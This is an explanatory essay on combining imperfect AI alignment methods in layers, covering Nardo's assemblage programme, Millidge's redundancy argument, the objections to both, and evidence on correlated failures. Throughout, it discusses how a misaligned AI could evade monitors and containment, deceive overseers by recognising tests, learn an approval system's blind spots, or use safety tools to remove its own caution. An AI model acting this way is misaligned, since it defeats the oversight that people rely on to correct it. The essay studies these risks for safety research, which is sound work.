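# Combining many imperfect AI alignment methods: Cleo Nardo's "hodge-podge" proposal and Beren Millidge's redundancy argument

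## What Nardo and Millidge propose

AI alignment is the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend, or at least make them behave as people intend. Researchers have proposed dozens of alignment methods, all of which can fail. Some shape what a system learns, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Others limit what the system can do or let people examine its internal workings.

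In the winter of 2022–23, Cleo Nardo and Beren Millidge each argued for combining alignment methods. Many people who work on the problem instead treat the methods as rivals and expect one of them, or one not yet invented, to be the solution. In *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 19 December 2022, Nardo asked what alignment research could look like with more than 6,000 full-time researchers and software developers, and proposed a programme for combining methods. The post is mostly about how to organize the work. Millidge, who by the end of 2022 had become head of research at Conjecture, a London alignment startup, made a shorter and more general argument in *The solution to alignment is many, not one*, published on a personal blog on 19 February 2023. That argument is about redundancy, the engineering practice of having more safeguards than a system needs so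 that it stays safe when some of them fail.

Nardo's "hodge-podge" proposal is that perhaps the only strategy that gets the chance of catastrophe below 90% is to use every half-baked protocol on an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Nardo and Millidge both question the common belief that alignment has a single solution. Nardo illustrates this belief by imagining a radio message from friendly aliens who have solved alignment, which people who hold the belief would expect to recommend one particular method. Millidge describes it as the all-or-nothing view that humanity is entirely doomed until it has the solution and entirely safe afterwards.

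Nardo expects to need the products of many lines of research together in the same AI system. This differs from the usual reason for funding many lines, which is that nobody can tell in advance which one will find the single answer.

### Four methods and an assemblage

Nardo works through an example with four methods, which the post calls "alignment primitives".

- **Boxing.** The AI runs on a server with no network connection and communicates with a person through a narrow channel.
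- **Quantilization.** The AI does not take the action with the highest score. It picks at random from the top few percent. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and the action that maximizes a flawed score may be the one that exploits the flaw.
- **Impact regularization.** The AI loses points for actions that change its environment a great deal.
- **Interpretability**, in the style of the researcher Chris Olah. People convert a neural network into a smaller graph whose parts carry labels that a human can read.

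Nardo then combines all four into one design, an "assemblage". The AI may send only a plain-text message of up to one kilobyte. It ranks the possible messages by *U* + *I*, where *U* is the best available proxy for human values and *I* is the impact term, then picks one at random from the top 1%. A person inspects the simplified graph of every network in the system throughout training, evaluation and deployment.

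Nardo suspects that this would be safer than any of the four methods alone but doesn't claim to know that it would work. One reason for caution is that the design, taken literally, would almost always send gibberish. A message of 1,000 characters, each drawn from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, can take about 10¹⁹⁷⁸ forms, so the top 1% still holds roughly 10¹⁹⁷⁶. When a commenter, Jay Bailey, pointed out that a quantilizer can still land on the dangerous maximum, Nardo replied that the chance is one divided by the number of actions in the top slice. That chance is tiny, but readable text also makes up a tiny share of the slice. A usable version would have to draw from messages that a sensible person might write, and the sketch has no step for that.

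An AI that sends gibberish is fairly safe, but Nardo says that people already know how to build safe, incompetent AI, and that the hard part is getting safety and competence together. The post calls the number of methods in an assemblage its "degree", and Nardo guesses that, on average, safety rises with degree while competence falls. The test for an assemblage is therefore whether it achieves a better tradeoff between the two than its parts do, which the post leaves open. In the comments, Nardo described a range of acceptable designs, below which assemblages are too unsafe to use and above which they are too incompetent. The commenter DragonGod had favored minimal assemblages, with no redundant parts, but Nardo would deploy one from the top of the range, with as many safeguards as the system can have and still do its job.

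### The five stages

The programme has five stages and is modelled on cryptography. Cryptographers build large systems from a stock of primitives, which are small, well-studied algorithms. If each primitive behaves as described, they can argue that the whole system does too. If someone breaks a primitive, cryptographers can replace it with another that meets the same description. Nardo wants a similar stock for alignment, so the first stage is to list every alignment method. The post links to eight overviews of the field, none of which is a complete list.

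In the second stage, researchers describe each method in three ways. The *type-signature* records what kinds of object the method takes and returns. The *documentation* states how the method should behave. The *implementation* is the Python code that determines how it actually behaves. A method is "broken" when its implementation lacks a property stated in its documentation. The post accidentally includes an example. Its Python function for quantilization correctly sorts the actions and keeps the top 1%, but then calls a sampling routine without specifying how many items to draw, so Python would stop with an error. Researchers could fix this implementation without changing the documentation or the rest of the system.

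The type-signatures for the example methods look like this (a "reward function" is the rule that scores an AI's behavior):

| Method | Goes in | Comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Impact regularization | a reward function | a reward function |
| Quantilization | a ranking of actions | one action |
| Interpretability | a large neural network | a small graph of readable concepts |
| Sandbox (a form of boxing) | output from the human, output from the AI, internal state | input to the human, input to the AI, internal state |

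They determine which methods can feed into which. Impact regularization turns one reward function into another, which is then used to rank the actions. Quantilization takes the ranking and returns an action, which the sandbox passes to a person. Quantilization can't feed into impact regularization, because it returns an action and impact regularization needs a reward function.

The third stage uses this to list the possible assemblages mechanically. Nardo proposes using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures compose, and models each method as a component with an internal state, inputs and outputs. An assemblage is a set of components plus a wiring diagram. Some sets of methods allow no wiring diagrams, while others allow infinitely many because a method may appear more than once.

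A design that fits together may still be useless, so the fourth stage is to find out which assemblages are reliable. Nardo calls this the hard step. Researchers look for an argument of the form Γ₁, …, Γₙ ⊢ Γ_A, meaning that if each of the *n* methods has the properties in its documentation Γ, then the assemblage *A* has the properties in its own. They can do this before anyone has working code. They also run experiments, testing the code in toy environments and checking its behavior. An assemblage counts as reliable when the argument is sound, the experiments give significant support, and every smaller assemblage inside it is reliable too.

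The last stage is deployment, which requires a reliable assemblage whose documentation includes the property "everything goes well". Developers might start from a competent but unsafe AI and add methods, or from a safe but incompetent one and remove methods. Nardo compares this to operators moving control rods in and out of a nuclear reactor.

The comparison with cryptography is strained for that last property, because cryptographers can state exactly what a good primitive guarantees, while nobody can yet state "everything goes well" in a form that a proof could use. In a comment under Nardo's post, Millidge agreed with the strategy of applying many methods to a system in parallel, but doubted that types and category theory could prove safety, as opposed to helping people think. Millidge wrote that a type-checker can confirm that a program returns a whole number, but not that the number is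 below 9,000. Two other commenters correctly replied that types can express such limits, and one named the proof languages Coq, Agda and Lean, which do this routinely. Millidge's larger doubt remains, because somebody still has to define the safe limit in formal terms.

### Three reasons to combine methods

Nardo lists eight reasons for the programme. Several are practical: it needs software engineers more than mathematicians, people can work on different parts at once, and many published ideas still have no code. The case for the strategy itself rests on three others, each of which assumes something different about the methods.

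One reason to combine methods is uncertainty about which one works. Suppose at least one of the twenty best methods is reliable, but nobody knows which. Using all twenty ensures that a reliable method is included, and the others can fail in any way that doesn't interfere with it.

The Swiss cheese argument starts from the assumption that none of the twenty methods is reliable. Each method is a layer of protection, meant to stop failures that the others miss. The model pictures these layers as slices of cheese with holes in them, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Nardo compares using twenty methods to rolling dice twenty times and being confident that at least one roll will succeed. He cites aircraft safety, the immune system and internet firewalls as examples of people or nature protecting messy things this way. Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested the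 older name "defense in depth", which means relying on several layers because you trust none of them alone.

In the fourth stage, every part of an assemblage has to be reliable, whereas the Swiss cheese argument starts from unreliable parts. These claims are compatible if "reliable" means performing as documented in the first and rarely failing in the second. A smoke detector that catches 80% of fires, and is labelled 80%, is reliable in the first sense but not the second. Nardo's programme could use layers like this, provided that someone has measured the 80%.

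Nardo's last reason is synergy, meaning that some combination of methods may work even if no method works alone. Quantilization and impact regularization are a plausible pair, which DragonGod also suggested. A random draw from the top 1% of actions can still pick a drastic one if the proxy for human values scores drastic actions highly, and the impact penalty lowers their ranking before the draw. Nardo is least confident in this reason and supports it with little more than the claims that synergy sometimes occurs and "we might be lucky".

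### Millidge's argument from engineering

Millidge argues by analogy, without a programme of stages or wiring diagrams. Engineers can't build an indestructible bridge, so they add generous safety margins and redundant supports to keep it standing when some parts fail. Computer security is a closer comparison, because attackers look for weak points. Even there, practitioners combine margins, overlapping defenses and frequent test attacks by their own side. They rarely try to build provably secure systems, which are very expensive at best. Millidge adds in a footnote that a proof of security would not be enough anyway, because it covers only the code, and an attacker can still break into the building or deceive an employee.

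The mathematical core is one line. If a misaligned AI has to defeat every one of *N* methods to cause a catastrophe, the chances of defeating each one multiply. Millidge prints the probability of doom as (1 − p(failure))^N, which is a slip. That expression gives the chance that every method holds. The argument needs p(failure)^N, the chance that every method fails. For ten methods that each fail one time in ten, the two come out very differently:

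- as printed, (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.35
- as the argument requires, 0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

The printed version would also make doom less likely as the methods got worse. In the next sentence Millidge writes of "our probability of failure", meaning people's failure, so the printed version can't be defended by reading "failure" as the AI's failure to break a method. The error doesn't affect the reasoning, and an earlier post on the same blog, *Probabilities multiply in our favour for AGI containment* (2022), states the point correctly in words. That post considers *N* independent layers and a probability *p* that the AI gets past any one of them. It is probably the earlier writing that Millidge mentions in the comment to Nardo.

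According to that earlier post, enough layers might stop an AI even if it has a high chance of beating each one, though the number needed can be large. If each layer stops half of all attempts, ten layers let through about one attempt in a thousand. If each stops only one in ten, ten layers let through 35%, and it takes 44 to get below 1%. These figures assume that failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. Millidge calls this assumption too optimistic immediately after stating the formula.

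This closely resembles an ensemble in machine learning, in which several models answer the same question and the system averages their answers or takes a vote. Neither Nardo nor Millidge makes the comparison, but it is a useful test of their argument because researchers can count how often an ensemble's members go wrong together. If three independent models each err 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Three independent safeguards with the same error rate all fail only 0.1% of the time, because just one has to work. Layered safeguards therefore benefit more from independence than votes do, and correlated failures weaken them more.

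Millidge sorts the methods into three groups by what they act on.

*Alignment*, in this narrower sense, means getting the AI not to want to harm people, through training on human feedback, well-designed reward functions, or interpretability that detects deception. *Constraint* means limiting how capable the AI is and preventing runaway self-improvement, through methods such as quantilization and limits on memory and computing power. *Containment* means stopping an AI that does want to do harm, through boxing, continual monitoring, and tripwires that shut the system down.

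A constraint method adds its own layer of protection and can also strengthen the other layers, because a weaker optimizer puts less pressure on each of them.

Millidge therefore thinks the usual way of criticizing a proposal is mistaken. Showing that a method could fail in some circumstances proves very little, because the same is true of every safeguard in use, and other methods may keep the AI out of those circumstances. Millidge wants critics to ask whether the method improves the odds enough to justify the resources it requires, how correlated it is with the other safeguards, and how far it makes up for their weaknesses. These questions are more useful than the formula. A mediocre method can be worth adding if it fails for different reasons than the others do, and a very good one may add nothing if it only repeats an existing check.

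### What became of the idea

Nardo ended the post by offering to continue if enough readers thought it worthwhile, perhaps starting with a summary of a book on the mathematics of connected systems. Readers were mostly encouraging, but Nardo seems not to have carried out the programme. The sequence of posts on Nardo's profile page, *Game Theory without Argmax*, presents a mathematical framework for modelling agents without utility functions or maximization, rather than a catalogue of methods and a library of code.

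The name "hodge-podge" caught on more than Nardo's research programme did. Researchers took up the idea of layering methods but mostly not the typed, swappable parts. In November 2023, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, an index of current research, gave "defence in depth / hodgepodge" as one of several labels for what the field was in fact doing, which it summarised as "We will throw together a dozen things which work in sub-AGIs and hope". Its companion, *Appendices to the live agendas*, puts quantilizers and impact measures, two of the four methods in Nardo's example, in a "graveyard" of ideas that seem dead. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists four outputs for the year under mild optimization, the family that includes quantilization, and 44 under a single branch of interpretability.

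The most developed later version is *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from the AI company Anthropic. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It proposes that developers train a model in the ordinary way and audit it at several points with many methods in parallel, including interpretability and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release and can repeat the process if they find a new warning sign. *Putting up Bumpers* calls the audits "largely-independent lines of defense" and predicts that about half a dozen, each built to a high standard, would be enough to catch dangerous misalignment in early human-level systems.

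The bumpers are detectors, whereas Nardo's box and impact penalty act on the AI while it works. An audit only shows people that they should retrain the model. Each time developers adjust a model until it passes, they select slightly for models that the audits cannot catch. The 2022 post on Millidge's blog describes an extreme case, in which a team tweaks its AGI after every failed safety check until it passes them all, then deploys it, and it kills everyone.

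Suppose that every retraining produces a new misaligned model and that each audit independently misses one such model in three. The chance that a misaligned model passes every audit within five rounds is then 45% with two audits and under 1% with six. Even with six, it rises to 13% after a hundred rounds. The real odds could be worse, because developers keep the changes that made the warnings stop. Without calculating probabilities, Anthropic similarly suggests that two or three bumpers might fail after a handful of rounds, while a full and excellent set could plausibly last for thousands.

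The essay also proposes a direct test, in which researchers who know every bumper build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past all of them. Success would show that the bumpers are inadequate, but failure would be weaker evidence that they are adequate, since a model can be misaligned in more ways than any team will try. Anthropic limits the plan to systems that are not substantially better than people at reasoning about AI safety. Millidge had set much the same limit in the comment to Nardo, saying that hodge-podge strategies suit the first AGI-like systems but would not contain a superintelligence that had already improved itself far beyond them.

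## Objections to stacking methods, and the replies

### The same hard cases

Millidge multiplies failure rates together, which assumes that alignment methods fail for different reasons. In a comment on Nardo's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that most ideas fail in roughly the same cases, because the same few hard subproblems defeat most plans. For examples, Wentworth pointed to *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

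Two items on the list show how one problem can affect several methods. Human raters make systematic errors, so an AI that learns perfectly from their ratings learns the errors too. Developers can train an AI's visible behavior, but they have no general way to give it a particular goal or check that it has that goal. Suppose developers train an AI on human ratings, add a monitor trained on human labels, and have a person read the AI's plans. A harmful plan that people tend to approve of could get through all three layers.

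Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, makes the case plan by plan. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities generalize far beyond its training but its good behavior does not. One plan is to train a second network to report the information an AI holds. Soares argues that after the turn, the AI may use concepts that the reporter cannot interpret. If the reporter keeps up, it has also become highly capable, and developers have to keep it honest through the same turn. Soares objects similarly to training an AI to be truthful, and thinks interpretability would solve the problem only if it succeeded wildly. The argument depends on a forecast that many researchers dispute, and Soares admits that the imagined dialogues in the post may misrepresent the plans.

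DragonGod replied to Wentworth that a well-constructed assemblage should have every safety guarantee that any of its parts has. If *G*(*p*) is the set of guarantees that a method *p* provides, the claim for an assemblage *A* is:

*G*(*A*) ⊇ *G*(*p*₁) ∪ … ∪ *G*(*p*ₙ)

If this is right, then whenever some single method works, an assemblage containing it works too. DragonGod offered the claim elsewhere in the thread as a conjecture and did not define "well constructed". The claim depends mostly on that definition, which has to rule out every case in which combining methods breaks a guarantee.

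Cryptographers have studied such cases. A robust combiner merges two schemes into one that stays secure even if either fails. In *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives*, Harnik, Kilian and colleagues built combiners for key agreement, in which two parties settle on a shared secret. They had more trouble with oblivious transfer, a building block for secure joint computation.

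Even plain stacking can lose a guarantee that one of the methods provides on its own. The obvious way to combine two ciphers is to encrypt a message with one and then encrypt the result with the other. According to *Folklore, practice and theory of robust combiners*, this preserves security against attackers who can encrypt messages of their choice, but not against attackers who can also request decryptions after seeing the ciphertext they want to break. Suppose the outer cipher is flawed and adds one bit that decryption ignores. An attacker can flip that bit, submit the result as a different ciphertext and get the secret message back, even if the inner cipher would have resisted this attack on its own.

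Even if DragonGod's conjecture is true, it doesn't answer Wentworth. A union contains only what at least one of its sets contains, so if no method has a guarantee for the hard case, the combination doesn't inherit one. The conjecture does support Nardo's argument from uncertainty, which assumes that at least one method works. If none does, the combination can handle the hard case only through synergy. Adding layers doesn't help either, because the failure rate can't fall below the frequency of cases that defeat every method. In the extreme case, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out, methods with identical failure modes give no extra protection.

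DragonGod, the proposal's most active defender in the comments, thought the hodge-podge hypothesis was probably false and expected a simple solution to exist, but still saw the research as a worthwhile hedge.

### Whether there is a working system to protect

Charlie Steiner objected that the Swiss cheese model starts with a system that works and protects it from accidents. Preventing accidents would not make a misaligned AI friendly, because its misalignment isn't the result of an accident. Steiner compared the proposal to designing a fusion reactor by combining the features of twenty designs that don't work. Some features help only in their original design, and others conflict, as when one needs outside resources and another seals the reactor off.

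DragonGod answered that AI safety has two basic approaches. People can try to give an AI values they would be happy for it to pursue, or they can put safeguards on an AI whose values may be wrong. The hodge-podge strategy takes the second approach.

Millidge's three groups help show how much of Steiner's objection this answers. Containment fits the Swiss cheese model well because it protects the world outside the server, which was working before anyone switched the AI on. If a box or a tripwire stops the AI, that world stays roughly as it was, whether or not the AI is friendly underneath. Much the same is true of constraint, since a limit on computing power can reduce the damage an AI does without improving its goals.

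The objection is much stronger against methods for giving an AI good values. Developers may combine human ratings with several reward functions, but the trained AI has whatever goals that mixture happened to produce. Several partly successful attempts to make an AI kind may not make it kind when combined. However, Millidge's group of alignment methods also includes using interpretability to detect deception, which works more like a safeguard. If it finds deception, developers can decline to release the model, even though the check hasn't improved the model's goals.

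DragonGod's distinction saves much of the strategy but makes it less ambitious. Safeguards alone don't make a misaligned AI do useful work in good faith, just as they don't make Steiner's reactor produce power. MIRI notes that a sponge is also very safe, and that building one won't stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) worries that researchers will build many small defenses because the main problem looks too hard to attempt. OscarD argues that someone eventually has to solve that problem, unless weaker AIs can solve it for us.

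### Layers that weaken each other

Nardo's rule of thumb is that an assemblage is safer than its parts. The formal version uses two terms that DragonGod defined in the comments. One assemblage *weakly dominates* another if it has all the other's guarantees, and *strongly dominates* it if it also has at least one more. Nardo then proposes that for any method *p*, assemblages *A*₁ and *A*₂, and wiring diagram *D*:

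if *D*∘(*A*₁⊗*p*) strongly dominates *A*₁, then *D*∘(*A*₂⊗*p*) weakly dominates *A*₂

The expression *D*∘(*A*⊗*p*) stands for the design you get by wiring *p* into *A*. A method that adds a guarantee to one assemblage never removes a guarantee from another.

The formula is weaker than the rule of thumb, because a method that never helps could do harm everywhere without violating the formula. It also protects only the guarantees the assemblage already had, not those of the added method, which DragonGod's conjecture does cover.

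Nardo also suggested that a counterexample would probably involve an AI using safety tools to modify itself. Many interpretability methods let a person learn about an AI's internal state, and many methods for corrigibility, meaning an AI's openness to correction, let a person change that state. These tools help only the people outside if the AI is sealed off and can't run code, but an AI that can write and run programs might use them to find and remove whatever makes it cautious. Developers would then have to treat the safety tools as dangerous and guard them with further layers of protection.

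Two methods can also interfere with each other even if the AI isn't scheming. Suppose a quantilizer picks at random from the top 1% of actions, and developers add a reviewer that looks at 100 such picks and keeps the best. If the reviewer ranks actions the same way as the quantilizer, the action it keeps will on average be in about the top 0.01%. Each component works as designed, but together they restore much of the optimization pressure that the quantilizer was meant to remove.

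The commenter Dalcy thought two of Nardo's hopes conflict. Nardo wants to describe methods by type so that their combinations are predictable, but also hopes for a "weird synergy" that nobody predicted. A fully mathematical description, as in cryptography, should rule out surprises, good or bad. A looser one allows good surprises, but also bad ones that a misaligned AI could exploit. Nobody in the thread resolved this. Descriptions of today's methods are much closer to the loose kind, so an assemblage's safety has to be tested as a whole, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly. Twenty methods have 190 pairs, not counting larger groups. OscarD adds that complicated defenses are harder to think about as a whole, which makes a mistake in the safety argument more likely.

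Layers also add expense and slow systems down. Another commenter, Jon Garcia, expected that it would be hard to persuade developers who compete on power and efficiency to adopt twenty of them. Nardo was more hopeful that the leading developers would coordinate, and thought that careful ones could stay ahead of careless ones despite the added expense and delay. Nardo and DragonGod both pointed out that companies already use ready-made cryptography, and DragonGod imagined firms buying alignment as a service in the same way. Some developers have at least accepted the principle of layering. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented the company's sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring as "defense in depth across the model lifecycle". It is less clear whether a company would keep a layer that made its product noticeably worse.

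### Rare failures over a long run

Chris Leong's doubt was about time. If a system runs for long enough in enough different circumstances, perhaps some rare outcomes are virtually guaranteed. If each use has a probability *q* of catastrophe, and uses are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* uses is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*

If *q* is one in a million, this comes to 63% after a million uses and 95% after three million. To keep it below 1% over a million uses, *q* has to be about one in 100 million.

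Independent layers would easily meet this strict requirement. If each layer fails one time in ten, six layers bring *q* down to one in a million and eight bring it down to one in 100 million, so a hundred times as many uses would require only two more layers. Leong's objection is therefore most serious when combined with Wentworth's. If one situation in a million defeats every layer for the same reason, adding more layers won't lower the 63%.

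One reply is that *q* needn't stay fixed, because people can learn from failures that aren't catastrophic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. A model that works for long periods has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and during limited internal use OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity.

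Learning from early failures works only if they are survivable and resemble the later, worse ones. MIRI stresses that nobody can learn from an error that kills everyone. The formula also assumes that each use is independent, but a persistent model may try many ways around an obstacle within a single task and learn from each attempt, so its tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than its first.

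### An adversary that attacks every layer

Redundancy may protect less against a misaligned AI than it does in a bridge, because the AI might look for weak points. Millidge concedes that a sufficiently powerful AI may be able to break every defense at once, in which case the correlation between failures would go to 1. OscarD explains that this could happen even if the layers have different weaknesses. An intelligent attacker can probe each layer and exploit its particular weakness, and a strong enough attacker can get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, installing more consumer firewalls and antivirus programs won't protect a company from a government that has undisclosed ways into the underlying software. In the comments on OscarD's post, Leong compared weak layers to six children lined up in front of a tank.

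OscarD would sometimes prefer one very secure layer to several. A commenter, zeshen, answered that safety engineers don't usually see this as a choice, because they add a second barrier even when the first is excellent. OscarD replied that limited budgets force the choice. Either way, Millidge needs a reason to think the AI can't simply get past every layer, and gives two.

The first is that, if people are careful, the AI doesn't know exactly which defenses it faces and can't find out without setting off alarms. In another post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, Millidge lists what an AI would need to know to deceive its overseers. It must know that its goals differ from theirs and that they would stop it if they found out. It must recognize tests, know what good behavior looks like in them, and know when it has really been deployed. If people inspect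 its internal workings, it needs a rough idea of how they do it.

Millidge weakens the claim that AIs lack this information in the same post, saying that the training data already contains much of it and that a model could work out nearly all of it from most of the internet. To keep models ignorant of it, Millidge proposes leaving alignment forums and machine-learning papers out of the training data, and guesses that removing the main sources would eliminate about 80% of the relevant material. Models that help with alignment research would need some of it back, so developers would first check a filtered model for safety and then train it further on the research. Even these models would not see the exact tests used on them.

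Rathi and Radford (2026) provide better evidence that such filtering is practical in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical material from training data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that filtering was cheap and effective, and became more effective as models grew. Removing individual tokens (words or pieces of words) did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. This supports Millidge's expectation that the cost would be low. But the results for medicine may not carry over to hiding from a model that it is under observation, because a capable model might infer this from its situation. A model with web access could also look up what its developers removed.

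Secrecy also conflicts with Nardo's programme, which begins by publishing a list of every alignment method and may release the code as an open library. Nardo considered whether the library might speed up AI capabilities, but not whether an AI might study it. Nardo models the programme on cryptography, where designers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. An assemblage built to that standard wouldn't need Millidge's first reply, which depends on keeping the design secret from an AI that may work alongside it for months. OpenAI has already found that a long-running model can learn the blind spots of an approval system.

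Millidge's second reply is that some layers limit the power an AI can use against the others. This is more convincing because it addresses the cause of the correlation. An AI with too little time or computing power to plan a coordinated attack is less likely to defeat all the layers at once. But the other layers then depend on the limit. Suppose the limit holds 90% of the time, and five other layers each fail independently with a probability of 10% while it holds and 90% once it breaks. The chance that all five fail is then about 6%, compared with 59% without the limit. Nearly all of the remaining 6% comes from the times when the limit breaks, so strengthening it would do more good than adding a sixth ordinary layer. Developers also have a commercial reason to loosen the limit, since it restricts the abilities they are trying to sell.

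Neither reply extends to a true superintelligence, and Millidge had already said the strategy would not work on one. MIRI agrees at least that boxing can work only on relatively weak AGIs, partly because a much smarter system could manipulate its guards. Millidge hoped that layers could help prevent early systems from improving themselves out of control. The layers would have to keep working until people had a better method.

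A mathematical proof of safety might be better, but nobody can yet say formally which conditions would make an AI safe, so Millidge's doubt about types applies here too. The commenter davidad still saw more promise in typed assemblages than in the Swiss cheese approach, and supported typed assemblages as a step toward stronger guarantees.

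## What reliability engineering says about independent failures

Millidge borrows redundancy from engineering. When engineers estimate its benefit, they usually allow for *common-cause failures*, in which one cause disables several redundant parts, instead of just multiplying failure rates. Debris in a shared water supply can stop two pumps, and so can a technician who makes the same mistake on both.

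### A floor that extra layers can't lower

The simplest way to allow for common causes is the beta-factor model. Suppose each layer fails with probability *p*. A share *b* of those failures comes from causes that disable every layer at once, and the rest come from causes that affect one layer alone. The chance that all *N* layers fail is then about:

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)^*N*

Adding layers shrinks only the second term, so the total never falls below *bp*. The table shows what happens when each layer fails one time in ten and a tenth of those failures are common to all layers.

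| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

With ten layers, the chance of total failure is 100 million times what independence predicts. The first three layers provide nearly all the benefit. After that, reducing *b* helps more than adding layers. Halving *b* would lower the chance of total failure with three layers to about 1 in 171, which no number of extra layers could achieve at the old value.

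The model is crude, because in it a common cause disables either everything or nothing. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), more detailed models have largely replaced it, but it can still help when data on common causes are scarce. Data on AI safeguards are very scarce, so the model may be useful for them.

### Two pumps in a nuclear plant

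For its own models of US nuclear plants, the NRC uses the alpha-factor model, which analysts can fill in directly from failure records. They take a group of *m* similar components and count the failure events in which exactly *k* of them failed from a shared cause. If that count is *n*ₖ, then:

αₖ = *n*ₖ / (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₘ)

For a pair of pumps, α₂ is the share of failure events in which both failed. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a value of 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, or about one event in 93.

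That looks small. But suppose that each pump fails to start one time in 1,000, and that either pump can do the job alone. Independence would put the chance of losing both at one in a million. If *Q* is the failure probability of a single pump, the alpha-factor model gives:

(α₁*Q*)² + α₂*Q* ≈ 0.98 in a million + 10.7 in a million ≈ 11.7 in a million

The pair is about twelve times as likely to fail as it would be if the pumps failed independently, and common causes account for 92% of the risk. The assumption of independence would be even less accurate for more reliable pumps. If each failed only one time in 10,000, the pair would fail 108 times as often as it would under independence, because the first term falls with the square of *Q* and the second only in proportion to *Q*.

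This formula is right only for staggered testing, in which staff test one pump at a time and check the other only if the first fails. If they always test both together, the second term becomes 2α₂*Q*/(α₁ + 2α₂), the first changes slightly, and the total rises to about 22 in a million. Testing both pumps gives two chances to find a lone failure but only one to find a joint failure, so the same value of α₂ in the records means that joint failures are about twice as likely as under staggered testing. Measurements of how often AI safeguards fail together will also have to account for how the tests were run.

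α₂ also depends on the cause of the failure. For pumps, Ma and colleagues give an α₂ of 0.0347 for failures caused by the surroundings, such as debris or heat, and 0.0194 for failures caused by human error. The first is about three times the overall figure.

Joint failures can become much less frequent in a working industry. Plants recorded 32.8 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. The counts don't show why this happened. They also don't show that α₂ fell, since α₂ is a ratio and other failures may also have become rarer.

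### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Pumps in the same plant share water, rooms and repair crews. The hope behind N-version programming was that people who solve a problem separately would have less in common. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer.

The classic test of this hope is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote an anti-missile program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

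Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

| Programs failing on the same case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, by the calculation in a blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson measured the gap with the statistic

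*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*))

where *K* is the observed number of joint failures, *n* is the number of cases, and *P* is the chance under independence that two or more programs fail on a given case. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. They got 100.51.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. All the common faults involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

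Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the study's programs had been written casually by students, that 200 tests were too few, and that the task was too small for the versions to differ much. They also said that their own, more disciplined experiments had produced different results.

Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The students had done their own testing, and the 200 cases were only an entry check for the experiment. The average program failed on 0.07% of cases, which was better than any rate the critics had published for their own programs. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that caused failures on some of the same cases as those of a student with none. The critics had counted identical faults without testing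 whether programs failed on the same cases, which is what matters for voting. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test this, on programs written by a method close to the critics' own, and also rejected independence.

Bishop (1995) raises a better objection in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. Many of the launch conditions are met if any group of radar points has a certain property, so a program that misjudges one group still gives the right answer if another group qualifies. Most internal errors are therefore hidden, and they show up on the same few cases in every program. Bishop thinks this effect could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently, so the launch task may be close to a worst case. Masking can't be the whole explanation, because the NASA programs had little room for it and still failed together.

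Voting still greatly reduced failures, even though the programs did not fail independently. Knight and Leveson report that a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, and a vote among three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have been far too confident.

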